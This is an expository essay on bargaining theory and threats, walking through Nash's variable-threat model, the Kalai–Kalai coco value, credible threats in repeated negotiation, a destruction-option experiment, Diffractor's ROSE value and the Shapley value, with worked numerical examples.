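The town could instead leave the racketeer free to make demands but ensure that he gains nothing by them. Shopkeepers can refuse to pay without having any power over him, but he must learn of their policy before he decides to threaten, and they must be prepared to suffer the fire if he doesn't believe them. An arbitrator who refuses to reward threats has to work out what settlement the parties would have reached if neither could threaten the other, and both sides have to accept her decision. A law against paying ransoms has the same aim, but it threatens the victim with punishment. All of these approaches still allow penalties for breaking agreements.

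Bargainers could also agree to limit the harm done when threats are carried out, as enemies sometimes do even while they go on fighting. Esteban and Sákovics mention countries at war that refrain from bombing civilians or from using particularly harmful weapons, and litigants who settle part of their dispute before trial. Each side can see when the other breaks such an agreement and can respond by widening the conflict, so these limits also depend on a threat. A threatener has little reason to accept a limit that weakens his bargaining position. If the limit reduces what he loses by carrying out his threats without weakening his position, he may make them more often.

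## How standard solutions reward the power to harm

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both take the disagreement point as given, so parties who expect an arbitrator to use one of them have a reason to change that point beforehand. Nash extended his theory to cover this in 1953. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten later called such cases bargaining with variable threats, where each party commits to what it will do if talks fail. Under fixed threats, the situation determines what happens without an agreement.

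### Nash's model of threats and demands

In Nash's game, each player first commits to a threat, which is the action (or random mixture of actions) it will take if there is no agreement. Each then learns the other's threat and demands a payoff. If some feasible outcome gives both players at least what they demand, they get their demands. If not, they must carry out their threats, even if they would now prefer not to.

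Many pairs of demands are equilibria, because if Alice demands exactly what Bob's demand leaves over, neither can gain by changing their demand. Nash selected one of these equilibria by supposing that the players are slightly unsure which demands are compatible. A higher demand then brings more if it succeeds but is more likely to fail. As the uncertainty shrinks to zero, the players' demands approach the Nash bargaining solution, with the payoffs from the two threats as the disagreement point.

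The players can therefore work out what settlement any pair of threats would lead to, and each chooses its threat for its effect on that settlement. With side payments, the effect is easy to calculate. Let W be the best joint payoff, and let d₁ and d₂ be what the players would get if they carried out their threats. The product of their gains is largest when the gains are equal, so each gains half of W − d₁ − d₂. The first player ends with

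d₁ + (W − d₁ − d₂) / 2 = (W + d₁ − d₂) / 2,

and the second with (W + d₂ − d₁) / 2.

Only the difference between the disagreement payoffs affects the division. The first player wants to maximize d₁ − d₂ and the second wants to minimize it, so they choose their threats as if they were playing a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with finitely many actions has a value *v*. The first player can guarantee getting at least *v* on average, and the second can prevent the first from getting more. The final payoffs are therefore W/2 + v/2 and W/2 − v/2.

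A threat increases the threatener's share if carrying it out would cost the other player more than it would cost the threatener. Harming Alice would cost Bob 4 dollars, because he would give up his own favourite option, and it would cost her *h* dollars. He therefore threatens harm if *h* is more than 4. Either way, he ends up with (12 + max(4, *h*)) / 2 dollars.

| Damage *h* | Bob's threat | Alice and Bob without a deal | Alice pays Bob | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
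|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no weapon, or *h* below 4 | own favourite | 0 and 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | harm | −8 and 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 20 | harm | −20 and 0 | 14 | −4 | 16 |
| 100 | harm | −100 and 0 | 54 | −44 | 56 |

Bob chooses joint best in every row, and in the last row he receives 56 dollars from a project worth 12. If he could raise *h* from 5 to 50 before the talks, his share would rise from 8.50 to 31 dollars. He would therefore pay up to 22.50 dollars for the increase, and she would pay as much to prevent it.

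Schelling's threatener can do well even when carrying out the threat would hurt him more than his victim, because he commits to one demand that she can only accept or refuse. In Nash's model, the players still bargain over terms after choosing their threats, so Alice can take advantage of how much disagreement would hurt Bob. If *h* is 1 and Bob threatens harm anyway, he ends up with only 6.50.

Armstrong's conditions would miss some of these threats. When *h* is between 4 and 12, Alice still gets more than the 0 she would get if Bob took his own favourite. The deal looks like a trade that benefits both when measured from that baseline, even though Bob's power to harm Alice has lowered her share.

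### The cooperative-competitive value

Ehud Kalai, who co-developed the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, returned to Nash's model with the computer scientist Adam Kalai in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011). They gave this division a simple formula and a name, the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. The formula splits every outcome into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players get the average of their payoffs. In the competitive part, each gets half of its lead over the other, which is negative for whoever is behind. The following table applies the formula to Alice and Bob when *h* is 20.

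| Bob's choice | Cooperative part, each | Competitive part, Alice | Competitive part, Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| own favourite | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| joint best | 6 | 4 | −4 |
| harm | −10 | −10 | 10 |

The coco value of a game is the best result of its cooperative part plus the value of its competitive part, played as a zero-sum game. Here, the best result of the cooperative part gives each player 6. In the competitive part, Bob does best by choosing harm, which moves 10 from Alice to him. Alice ends with −4 and Bob with 16, as in Nash's model.

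Other bargaining theories give the same answer when the parties can pay each other. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that improving on any given pair of threats then always means giving both players the largest possible equal gain. It makes no difference whether an arbitrator maximises the product of the gains or follows Kalai and Smorodinsky, so she can't remove the reward for harm by switching between these formulas. Raiffa's scheme agrees with them too, so the coco value gives the two musicians the same payoffs as Braithwaite's method did. (*Cooperative strategic games* (2021), by Elon Kohlberg and Abraham Neyman, defines a value for any number of players that equals the coco value when there are two.)

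The same formula covers bargains in which nobody has a weapon. Kalai and Kalai imagine two hot-dog vendors choosing between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first earns 3 dollars a customer and the second earns 1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. Without an agreement both go to the beach, where the first makes 300 dollars and the second makes 100. They could make 680 together if the first had the beach to himself and the second went to the airport. Going to the beach is also each vendor's best move in the contest over the difference between their profits, which the first wins by 200. The coco value is therefore 440 for the first and 240 for the second, so the first pays the second 160 to stay away from the beach. If they couldn't make side payments, they would toss a coin for the beach under the Nash solution, for average profits of 420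 and 140.

The second vendor threatens only to keep competing, which he would do anyway. The coco value treats this threat just like Bob's threat of harm, because the calculation uses only the payoffs the threats would produce.

### The condition that makes weapons pay

Kalai and Kalai showed that when both players know all the payoffs, the coco value is the only rule that satisfies five conditions:

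- Pareto efficiency: the players' shares add up to the best joint payoff.
- Shift invariance: adding a fixed amount to one player's payoff in every outcome raises that player's share by the same amount and leaves the other's unchanged.
- Payoff dominance: a player whose payoff is higher than the other's in every outcome receives at least as large a share.
- Invariance to redundant strategies: a new action that only reproduces a random mixture of existing ones changes nothing.
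- Monotonicity in actions: a player never loses by gaining an action.

A sixth condition, needed when players have private information, says that a player never gains by knowing less.

These conditions sound harmless, but together they require Alice to pay for Bob's weapon. Let *h* be 20, and for the moment add 20 dollars to each of Alice's payoffs. Own favourite now gives Alice 20 and Bob 4, joint best gives her 30 and him 2, and harm gives both nothing. The best total is 32. Alice is never behind Bob, so by payoff dominance she gets at least half, which is 16. (Strictly, that condition applies only if she is ahead in every outcome, but adding a cent to her payoffs breaks the tie.)

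Bob must also get at least 16. If Alice gains a second action that pays each of them 16 whatever Bob does, the best total is still 32. The new action can't hurt Alice, so it can't help Bob. Removing all of Bob's actions except harm can't help him either. In the two remaining outcomes, both players get nothing or both get 16, so neither is ahead and they split the 32 equally. Bob gets 16 in this reduced game, so he must get at least 16 in the full game. Each therefore gets exactly 16, and subtracting Alice's 20 leaves her with −4.

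The last step depends on monotonicity in actions. Bob gets 16 when his only option is to harm, so he must get at least 16 when he also has a better option, even though he would then have no wish to harm anyone. A rule that starts from an equilibrium of what the players would do without a deal and splits the remaining gains equally could satisfy the other four conditions. It would give Bob 8 however large *h* was, but it would violate monotonicity.

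Kalai and Kalai defend the condition with the example of two neighbours who share a lawn. If exactly one of them waters it, that neighbour gets 1 and the other gets 5. If neither or both water it, they get nothing. It seems fair for one to water and the other to pay her 2, so that each ends with 3. If the second neighbour's sprinkler breaks and they make no deal, the first will still water the lawn, since 1 is better than nothing, and the second will get 5. A rule that used this no-deal outcome as its starting point would reward him for the breakdown, and both neighbours would have a reason to break their own sprinklers first. Under the coco value, each still gets 3.

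This is a good reason not to punish people for being able to do useful things. But the condition treats a sprinkler, which can help to water a lawn, the same as Bob's weapon, which adds nothing to the best total that he and Alice can achieve. Unlike the coco value, Diffractor's ROSE value, a later rule for two parties, does not reward purely destructive power.

Even in the lawn example, the coco value rewards a threat. The neighbour with the working sprinkler gets 3 instead of 1 because she could leave the grass dry, which would deprive her of 1 and the other neighbour of 5. Kalai and Kalai reply that if he can walk away from the talks, she can walk away first and irrevocably order her gardener to water only if the other neighbour pays her 4. They think an arbitrator should balance such rival commitments, but they concede that the result may be unfair if the lawn belongs to her and he only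 enjoys looking at it.

Payoff dominance does prevent a player from gaining under the coco value by a threat that would hurt her more than the other player. Suppose the first player can give both players 2, or can reduce the second to 0 at a heavy loss to herself. The coco value gives each of them 2. A common alternative starts from the players' maximin values and splits the remaining gain equally. It gives her 3 and him 1, because it counts the worst she can do to him but ignores what she would lose by doing it. In the running example, this alternative gives Bob 8 + *h*/2, which is 18 when *h* is 20. An arbitrator who replaced the parties' chosen threats with their maximin values would therefore reward Bob even more for having the weapon.

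### Whether Alice has to accept

Arbitration under the coco value can be voluntary, and no player gets less than its maximin value. That protects Alice very little, since −44 is still better than −100.

Kalai and Kalai describe a procedure in which the players decide at the same time whether to take part, and each commits to an action it will carry out if either declines. If *h* is 20 and Bob names harm, Alice loses 20 if she declines. If both take part, they choose joint best and divide the 12 dollars equally, and then Alice pays Bob 10 because of the action he named. She ends with −4, which is better for her than losing 20.

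But if Bob expects Alice to decline arbitration, he does better to name his favourite action, since he will have to carry out whatever he names. She then gets 0 and he gets 4. Neither can gain by switching, so this is also an equilibrium, and Alice prefers it to the one with arbitration. Kalai and Kalai accept that either may occur and suggest that the players' sense of fairness may determine which one does. The arbitrator helps Bob by making his threat binding, so a reputation for declining could help Alice a good deal.

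### Threats that must be credible

Unless Bob has committed to carrying out his threat, it is empty in a single meeting, but in long negotiations he may punish a refusal to get a better deal later. Economists studied this in the early 1990s in wage talks, where a union and a firm exchange offers and the union decides whether to strike in the meantime.

In *Extreme Equilibria in a General Negotiation Model*, Houba and Wen (2007) analysed a general version. Two players take turns to propose an agreement, as in Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model. If the other player rejects the proposal, both choose actions that determine their payoffs for that period, and then that player makes the next proposal. There is no last period, and the solution must be subgame perfect.

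A player will carry out a costly action if what it gives up today is no more than what it expects to gain later. Let *d* be its payoff today if it carries out the threat and *g* the most it could get today by doing something else. Let *v* be its average payoff from tomorrow on if it does carry out the threat, and *m* its lowest equilibrium payoff from tomorrow on, which it can expect if it doesn't. If δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much it cares about the next period relative to this one, the threat is credible when

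(1 − δ)(*g* − *d*) ≤ δ(*v* − *m*).

Suppose that Alice and Bob face their usual choice every day until they agree, that *h* is 20, and that both are very patient. In one equilibrium, Bob takes his own favourite on every day without a deal, and they settle on about 8 a day for him and 4 for her. In another, he harms her for a day whenever she rejects his proposal, but takes his own favourite when he rejects hers. If he ever fails to punish her, they switch to the first equilibrium. Applying Houba and Wen's conditions to this case gives him almost 18 a day and her about −6. His threat is credible because harming her for a day lowers his payoff by 4, while failing to do so would lower it by about 10 on every later day.

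Bob gets more here than the 16 he would get in Nash's model, where the same threat applies no matter who causes the disagreement, and carrying out a harmful one also leaves him with nothing. Here he can harm Alice when she refuses and keep his 4 when he refuses. This leads to the same split as starting from their maximin values.

Payoffs between those of these two equilibria are also possible, and Houba and Wen emphasise that such models usually have many equilibria, some with long delays or no agreement at all. Requiring threats to be credible therefore doesn't settle how much Bob's weapon is worth, because that depends on what each expects the other to do after a refusal. If both knew which day was the last, Bob would not harm Alice on that day, and by reasoning backwards she could ignore his threats on every earlier day too.

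Credibility can also depend on patience. Houba and Wen report that Wilko Bolt found a mistake of this kind in a strike model by Raquel Fernandez and Jacob Glazer. The strategies meant to give the firm its worst outcome are not an equilibrium if the firm is less patient than the union. When players differ in patience, they can also gain by shifting payoffs over time, so a player may deliberately make a proposal that the other will reject.

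### The nuclear option

Real people might make or fear threats that a selfish player would never carry out. Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024), in *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, tested this with pairs of strangers who had a minute to divide 100 tokens online. If they failed to agree, each received a known amount between 30 and 60 tokens. In some sessions, one player, B, could then cut the other player A's payoff to zero, but doing so also cut her own to 9 tokens. If both players were selfish and rational, and knew this about each other, the option would make no difference.

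Heinicke and colleagues give two reasons why it might. Player B may care about her share of the total as well as her own payoff, or she may act on impulse. They measure the first motive, spite, on a scale from 0 to 1. If disagreement would give A 60 tokens and B 30, B prefers destruction when her spite is above about 0.52. If the amounts are reversed, the threshold rises to about 0.82, because she has more to lose and is already ahead.

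A threat can shift the agreement even if B has no spite at all, as long as there is some probability *p* that she will use the option on impulse. In the model, her share of an agreement then changes by

*p* × (A's loss − B's loss) / 2.

This is the same comparison as in Nash's model, except that the threat is weighted by *p*, the chance that B will carry it out. When disagreement would give A 60 tokens and B 30, destruction costs A 60 and B 21. If *p* is one in ten, the option to destroy raises B's share by about 2 tokens. When disagreement would give A 30 and B 60, destruction costs A 30 and B 51, so the option slightly weakens B's position.

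In the experiment, 85% of B-players never used the option, and fewer than 3% of all negotiations ended in destruction. B-players used it more often after failed talks when A had more to lose and they had less. They also got significantly better terms on average in the agreements they reached. When B-players had to activate the option before using it, and A could see the activation, A-players raised their offers by about 8 tokens afterward.

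Yet B-players did not earn significantly more overall, while A-players lost about 2.5 tokens on average. Some B-players gave up their own tokens by using the option. Others reached agreements that gave the pair less in total than disagreement would have, and such agreements were more common when the option existed. Joint payoffs were about 3% lower than in sessions without it.

The case in which A stood to lose 60 and B only 21 gives the fairest comparison with Nash's model, which predicts that B would have gained 19.5 tokens if she could have committed to destruction. B-players gained 1.8 tokens on average when the option was available and 6.7 when they could activate it during the talks. A-players lost 7.4 and 9.8 tokens, respectively. A-players never learned during the experiment whether anyone had used the option against them, and before the talks participants had generally overestimated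 how often B-players would use it. A-players with more experience might therefore have conceded less.

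## A two-party rule that gives nothing for destructive power

Bob gains from his weapon under the coco value because the calculation starts from a threat he would choose only for its effect on the bargain. An obvious fix is to start from what he would do for his own sake if the talks failed. He then gains nothing from a weapon he doesn't want to use, but tiny differences in his tastes can greatly change the division. In 2022, the forum author Diffractor proposed the ROSE value, a rule that avoids both problems.

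### Starting from selfish choices

Diffractor had tried the obvious fix in an earlier post, *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, arguing that a party's fallback should be taken seriously only if it is the best response to the other party's fallback. Someone who picks a fallback just to frighten the other side will regret it when some negotiations fail. Diffractor therefore proposed that the parties fall back on a correlated equilibrium and split the remaining gains equally. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal, such as a traffic light, tells each party what to do, and nobody can gain by disobeying while the others obey. A Nash equilibrium is the special case without a shared signal.

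For Alice and Bob, the fallback is own favourite, so she ends with 4 and he ends with 8 however large *h* is.

Suppose Bob also has a fourth option that pays Alice 6 and Bob 4 − ε, where ε is tiny and may be positive or negative. Joint best is still the pair's best choice. If ε is one cent, Bob still prefers own favourite and the division stays the same. If ε is minus one cent, he prefers the new option. The fallback then becomes 6 for Alice and 4.01 for Bob, which leaves only 1.99 to split. Alice ends with almost 7 dollars instead of 4, so a two-cent change in how much Bob values one option moves about three dollars from him to her.

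A rule is continuous if small enough changes in the payoffs cause only small changes in the result. This rule is not continuous, and Bob could exploit the jump by lying about a preference that no arbitrator could measure. The rule also allows some threats to work. Suppose the fourth option instead costs Alice 100 dollars and gives Bob a little pleasure, so that he values it at 4.05. It is now his selfish choice, and splitting the gains from there gives him about 58 dollars and leaves Alice with about −46. Bob gains 50 dollars from a taste for cruelty worth five cents to him, so people would have good reason to acquire such tastes or to hire someone who has them.

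Diffractor argues for continuity on the grounds that a small conditional payment can undo a small change in preferences. For example, Alice could promise to pay Bob six cents if they reach no deal and he chooses the own-favourite option over the cruel one. He would then go back to the own-favourite option, so it would be odd if his new taste had changed the bargain by much more than six cents.

A fallback that Treutlein suggests for bargaining without threats has the same weakness. It gives each party the best payoff it can secure when the others choose the Pareto-optimal response that is worst for it. Bob's harmful option doesn't count, because another of his choices would leave both parties better off. But Alice's fallback still jumps from 0 to 6 when the fourth option's payoff to Bob rises from 3.99 to 4.01.

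When both parties can act, there are often many correlated equilibria, and Diffractor had no principled way to choose among them. A reader also objected to the premise that threats aren't credible when carrying them out would hurt the person making them. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who can choose her whole policy in advance may do best to commit to going straight, and she may mean it. An arbitrator therefore can't dismiss every such threat as a bluff, but that isn't a reason to reward one.

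### Threat-resistance

The condition that Diffractor wanted a rule to satisfy is easy to state precisely. Take any game in which party 1 chooses an action *a₁*, party 2 chooses *a₂*, and party *j* receives *u_j*(*a₁*, *a₂*). Now let each party *i* also choose an amount *x_ij* of party *j*'s utility to destroy, anywhere from zero up to some finite limit *D_ij*. Party *j*'s payoff becomes

*u_j*(*a₁*, *a₂*) − *x*₁*_j* − *x*₂*_j*.

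A rule is threat-resistant if, for every choice of the limits, it gives each party the same share in this enlarged game as in the original one.

Here, a party can destroy the other's utility alongside any action without losing any of its own, and the amount destroyed doesn't depend on what the other party does. A party can also destroy its own utility, which a proof below uses. The limits on destruction can differ, so one party may be able to destroy a great deal of utility and the other none.

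The coco value fails this test. Suppose Bob has no weapon and Alice acquires a button that destroys 50 dollars' worth of his utility. If each played to maximize their own payoff minus the other's, Alice would now lead by 46 dollars instead of trailing by 4, so the coco value raises her share from 4 to 29 dollars.

Together with continuity, threat-resistance also covers people who slightly enjoy doing harm. If Bob is indifferent to pressing a button that hurts Alice, he gets nothing for not pressing it. If he would enjoy pressing it a little, he should get only a little more.

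### When only Bob can act

Diffractor proved that for games like Alice and Bob's, where one party acts and the other can only pay, a single rule satisfies these five conditions:

- Maximin dominance: neither party gets less than its maximin value.
- Threat-resistance.
- Invariance to redundant strategies, as under the coco value.
- Pareto efficiency, also as under the coco value.
- Monotonicity for Bob: Bob never gains by losing an action.

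The rule gives Bob the highest payoff he could get by acting selfishly and gives Alice the rest. Bob therefore gets 4 and Alice gets 8, whatever *h* is. She pays him 2 dollars to choose joint best, or a cent more if he needs a reason to prefer it.

The result comes from a forum post that was not peer reviewed, but its proof is short enough to check by hand. The proof starts from a different game and turns it into the real one.

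1. Let Bob have only two options. One is joint best, which gives Alice 10 and Bob 2. The other is an imaginary button that gives Alice 8 and Bob 4. Alice gets at least 8 whatever he does, and he can guarantee himself 4. These amounts add up to 12, which is all there is, so maximin dominance and efficiency leave no other division.
2. Let Bob destroy any amount of either party's utility alongside either option. By threat-resistance, the shares are still 8 and 4.
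3. Give Bob back own favourite and harm. He could already produce both results. If he presses the button and destroys 8 of Alice's utility, she gets 0 and he gets 4, just as with own favourite. If he destroys 8 + *h* of hers and 4 of his own, the result is the same as harm. The restored options are therefore redundant, and the shares don't change.
4. Take away the button and the power to destroy, which leaves Bob with his three original options. He has lost actions, so by monotonicity he can't get more than 4. He can still choose own favourite, so by maximin dominance he can't get less. Efficiency gives the other 8 to Alice.

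The same argument works for any list of options. An option that gives Alice less than her share under the rule can't give Bob more than his best selfish payoff, so he can imitate it by pressing the button and destroying something. He can't imitate an option that gives her more, so joint best had to be in the game from the start.

Anyone who thinks Bob deserves part of the gain has most reason to question the last step. The button lets Bob give Alice 8 dollars at no cost to himself, and without it she can get that much only by paying him. A hard bargainer would say that losing the button strengthens Bob's position, just as Schelling's house buyer gains by giving up his freedom to pay more. Monotonicity doesn't let Bob gain this way, so the five conditions rule out some ordinary hard bargaining along with extortion. By contrast, a rule that splits the gain equally, measured from Bob's selfish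 choice, can raise his share when he loses an option. If the fourth option pays Alice 6 dollars and Bob 4.01, for example, he would pay almost 3 dollars to be rid of it.

The rule is continuous because a small change in Bob's payoffs can change his best selfish payoff only slightly. The proof does not use this property. The table compares the rule with the equal split.

| Bob's fourth option | Equal split: Alice | Equal split: Bob | ROSE: Alice | ROSE: Bob |
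|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 for Alice, 3.99 for Bob | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 for Alice, 4.01 for Bob | 6.995 | 5.005 | 7.99 | 4.01 |
| −100 for Alice, 4.05 for Bob | −46.025 | 58.025 | 7.95 | 4.05 |

In the last row, Bob still earns something by having a cruel taste, but only five cents, which is what indulging it would be worth to him.

All this assumes that Bob receives the full amount Alice sends. ProgramCrafter (2024), in *Looking for intuitions to extend bargaining notions*, suggested a variant in which only a fraction α of each transfer arrives, but did not work it out. Alice would then have to send 2/α dollars to compensate Bob for choosing joint best. If α were less than 1/5, that would cost her more than the 10 dollars she gains.

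### A pricing procedure with the same result

Economists have reached the same division in a different way. The preprint *Sequential Pricing Mechanisms for Surplus Division* (Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues, 2026) studies how a group can choose the best option for everyone when an arbitrator doesn't know the members' preferences but the members know one another's.

In the two-party procedure, Alice puts a price on each of Bob's options. Prices can be negative, and they must add up to zero. Bob can accept the prices, choose an option and pay Alice its price. Or he can reject them all and choose an option without payment.

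Alice's best plan is to set a price of −2 for joint best, meaning she pays Bob 2, and a price of 1 for each of the other options. If Bob accepts, he gets 4 from joint best, 3 from own favourite and −1 from harm. If he rejects, he can get 4 from own favourite. He therefore gains nothing by refusing joint best, and Alice ends with 8.

Funaki and colleagues prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives this division. Bob never has to accept less than 4, because he can reject the offer. Alice can get as close to 8 as she likes by offering slightly more than 2 for joint best. These amounts add up to the total available, so neither party can get more.

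Bob does much worse without the right to reject. Echenique and Núñez (2022) introduced a procedure that lacks this right in *Price & Choose*, and Funaki and colleagues built on it. In that procedure, Alice can set prices that make all the options equally good for Bob, and he gets only the average of his payoffs, which is 2, while she gets 10. A second weapon as useless to him as the first would lower that average to 1.50.

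The procedure with a right to reject shows that two selfish people could reach the ROSE division without an arbitrator to calculate it. But it protects Alice only because she moves first and Bob can't bind himself. If he could commit beforehand to choosing harm unless she paid him 11 dollars, she would be better off paying. So someone has to enforce the order of moves and disregard any such commitment.

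Funaki and colleagues also let chance decide who sets the prices and who chooses. On average, each party gets half the best joint payoff plus half the difference between its own best selfish payoff and the other's. These payoffs also don't depend on *h*, but Alice gets 9 and Bob only 3, because half the time she would choose among what were Bob's actions. Their model concerns a joint decision that either person might make. The ROSE value leaves each party in control of its own actions, so the two approaches agree only when there is a single chooser.

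### When both parties can act

For games in which both parties have several actions, Diffractor also averages over two orders of play, but in a different way. Suppose party 1 has the initiative. It commits to a move *m*, knowing that party 2 will respond selfishly unless someone pays it not to. Party 1 can then pay party 2 just enough to make the response that is best for the pair. What party 1 gets is its extractable surplus:

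S₁(*m*) = max over *r* of [*u₁*(*m*, *r*) + *u₂*(*m*, *r*)] − max over *r* of *u₂*(*m*, *r*),

where *r* stands for party 2's possible responses. Let E₁ be the largest extractable surplus that any move gives party 1, and define E₂ in the same way for party 2.

Party 2 can then make an offer of its own. It guarantees party 1 the amount E₁ if both do what produces the best joint payoff W, and it keeps the remaining W − E₁. If party 2 has the initiative instead, it gets E₂ and party 1 gets W − E₂. A fair coin decides the order, so on average party 1 receives

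W/2 + (E₁ − E₂)/2

and party 2 receives W/2 + (E₂ − E₁)/2. The name ROSE stands for Random-Order Surplus Extraction. The formula looks like the coco value, but the parties compare how much each can extract, whereas the coco value compares how they would do in a fight.

With Alice and Bob, the order makes no difference. Alice can extract 12 − 4 = 8. Bob can extract only his own payoff of 4, because Alice has no other action that he could pay her to take. The formula gives Alice 6 + (8 − 4)/2 = 8.

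The order matters for the two hot-dog vendors, who earn 3 dollars and 1 dollar per customer. Their joint profit is highest, at 680 dollars, when the first is at the beach and the second is at the airport.

If the first vendor has the initiative, he goes to the beach. The second could make 100 by joining him there, so he pays her enough to leave her with 100 and extracts 580. If she has the initiative, she goes to the beach. He could make 300 by following her, but together they would make 440 if he went to the airport, so she can extract 140. The ROSE value therefore gives him 560 and her 120. The coco value gives them 440 and 240, as does splitting the gains from a deal equally, relative to what they would do without one. Switching from the coco value to the ROSE value halves the second vendor's income, even though neither vendor has a weapon.

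In these calculations, a party can randomize its move, and the responding party sees the probabilities but not the result, because seeing the result would make moving second too valuable. Suppose Alice wins a dollar from Bob if their coins match and loses one if they don't, but she can also pass and win 50 cents. If she could see his coin before choosing, she would always win a dollar. If she knows only that he tosses it fairly, her best choice is to pass and get 50 cents, which is also her maximin value.

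The calculation also needs a limit on which commitments count. If party 2 could commit to a policy before party 1 moved, it could threaten to punish anything except surrender. Party 1 could then commit to a way of responding to such policies, and so on without end. Diffractor thinks the later stages all lead towards the same strategy of hurting the other side as much as possible unless it gives in. The ROSE value therefore uses only the earliest stage, where one party moves and the other does what is best for itself. This limit is a choice, and a party that can commit at a later stage may not accept it.

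### Why a destruction button cancels out

Suppose party 1 can destroy an amount *x* of party 2's utility alongside its move. Whatever party 2 does in response, its payoff is lower by *x*, and so is the pair's total. Both terms of the extractable surplus therefore fall by the same amount:

[max (*u₁* + *u₂*) − *x*] − [max *u₂* − *x*] = S₁(*m*).

Party 1 gains nothing by pressing the button. Destroying its own utility would lower only the first term, so it would lose. Party 2's buttons don't change this calculation, because destroying party 1's utility brings party 2 no benefit, destroying its own makes it worse off, and either would lower the total. E₁ is therefore the same as before. The same argument applies to E₂, and W doesn't change because the best joint outcome involves no destruction, so both shares stay the same.

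Alice could use the 50-dollar button, for example, to reduce the best total from 12 to −38 and Bob's best selfish payoff from 4 to −46, but the difference between them would still be 8. She would make Bob far worse off, but she would also destroy the money they could have used to compensate each other.

The cancellation works only if the button does the same damage whatever party 2 does. It doesn't guarantee the same protection against conditional threats, which harm the other party only if it responds in certain ways, so Diffractor called the value threat-resistant rather than threat-proof. Diffractor was also less sure of the general formula than of the result for a single actor. A similar uniqueness proof exists for two active parties, but it relies on conditions that Diffractor didn't find obvious enough to be satisfying.

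### What the rule gives up

The coco value rewards a party for having weapons because it never lets a party lose by gaining an action. The ROSE value meets that condition when only one party can act, but not when both can. The game of Chicken suggests why dropping the condition may be reasonable. If a driver's car left the factory without a steering wheel, a sensible opponent swerves and she does well. If her car had a wheel, the opponent could ask her to take a turn at swerving, so gaining that option could leave her worse off. The earlier post makes a similar point about weapons. You might pay a lot to someone whom bad luck had left with no option but to hurt you, but that is no reason to pay someone who could just as well do something else.

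Giving up the condition also has a drawback. In the lawn example, where the neighbour who waters gets 1 and the other gets 5, the ROSE value gives each of them 3 if both sprinklers work. If one sprinkler breaks, only the other neighbour can water. Her best selfish payoff is 1, so she gets 1 and the neighbour with the broken sprinkler gets 5. He could therefore raise his payoff from 3 to 5 by breaking his own sprinkler. The ROSE value removes the incentive to build useless weapons, but it can still reward people for destroying something useful.

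Sellers may also find the rule hard to accept. One forum commenter imagined a baker who has already made a loaf and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. The baker's best selfish payoff is nothing, so under the rule the customer owes him only a cent. The commenter asked how an honest baker could make a profit this way.

Part of the answer is for the baker to bargain before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, he can refuse to start until a customer who wants the loaf promises him $1.01. If there is only an even chance that she will want it, she can promise to pay $2.02 if she does. On average, he then covers his costs, including any wages he could have earned elsewhere. If another customer would pay $3 for the loaf, that becomes his best selfish payoff and the price rises to match.

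But the baker still gets only a cent of the gain from trade, even if the customer would have paid 20 dollars. Diffractor proved that no party receives more under the ROSE value than the highest payoff it could reach without being paid, but was unsure what to make of this. The limit seems unfair to someone who can do others a great deal of good but has little to gain from it directly.

The baker does better if the game lets him insist on a price. Suppose the finished loaf is worth 3 dollars to the customer, and she gets it only if both name the same price. If he has the initiative, he names 3 dollars, and she agrees because she would get nothing by refusing. If she has it, she names zero and gets the full 3 dollars of value herself. The ROSE value then gives each of them 1.50 dollars, the same as an equal split. He profits from a move that wastes the loaf unless she responds as he wishes,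 so a rule that lets him bargain this way also leaves some room for people who make harm conditional on how the other side responds.

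## Threats among three or more parties

Adding a third party can make a threat more valuable, even if nobody gains a new way to do harm. Suppose Erin and Frank will each receive 6 dollars from the sale of something they own together, but the sale needs Erin's signature. If she refused to sign, each would lose 6 dollars, so her power to refuse earns her nothing under the coco value. Now suppose a third owner, Grace, would also receive 6 dollars. Refusing would cost Frank and Grace 12 dollars in total and still cost Erin only 6. Frank and Grace could form a coalition against Erin, but either of them could also join Erin against the other. A rule for three parties therefore has to consider what every possible coalition could do to everyone outside it.

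### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the standard way to divide a gain among many parties in 1953. It starts from the worth *v*(S) of each coalition S, which is the total that its members can obtain together. The parties join one at a time in a random order, and each claims the amount by which it raises the worth of the group. The Shapley value of party *i* is its average claim over all possible orders:

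average of [*v*(earlier arrivals and *i*) − *v*(earlier arrivals)].

*Hodge Allocation for Cooperative Rewards* (Lim, 2023) illustrates this with three people, one who has a left-hand glove and two who each have a right-hand glove. Suppose a pair sells for 6 dollars and a single glove is worthless. The owner of the left-hand glove adds nothing if she arrives first and 6 dollars if she arrives second or third, so she gets 4 dollars on average. Each of the others adds 6 dollars only by arriving second, just after her. That happens in one of the six possible orders, so each gets 1 dollar.

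Shapley proved that this division is the only one that satisfies all four of these conditions. The shares must add up to what everyone can obtain together. Parties that add the same amount to every coalition must get equal shares, and a party that never adds anything must get nothing. If the parties play two unrelated games, each party's share in the combined game must be the sum of its shares in the two.

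### How much a coalition is worth

Two gloves sell for the same price whatever the third owner does, but a coalition's worth is harder to define when outsiders can affect it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the theory of coalitions, defined it as the total its members can guarantee themselves whatever the outsiders do. Shapley used the same definition.

Erin can guarantee herself 6 dollars by signing, and she and one other owner can guarantee themselves 12. Frank and Grace can't guarantee themselves anything, even together, because Erin might refuse to sign. Erin therefore adds 6, 12 or 18 dollars, depending on whether she arrives first, second or third. On average she gets 12, which leaves 3 for each of the others.

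This calculation assumes that Erin signs when it measures what she can get and that she refuses when it measures what the others can get. It ignores what refusing would cost her, as does the two-party rule that starts from maximin values. Her share would still be 12 if she also had to pay a 6-dollar fine for refusing. *Cooperative strategic games* quotes Shapley's own remark that the method doesn't distinguish between threats that damage only the threatened party and threats that damage both.

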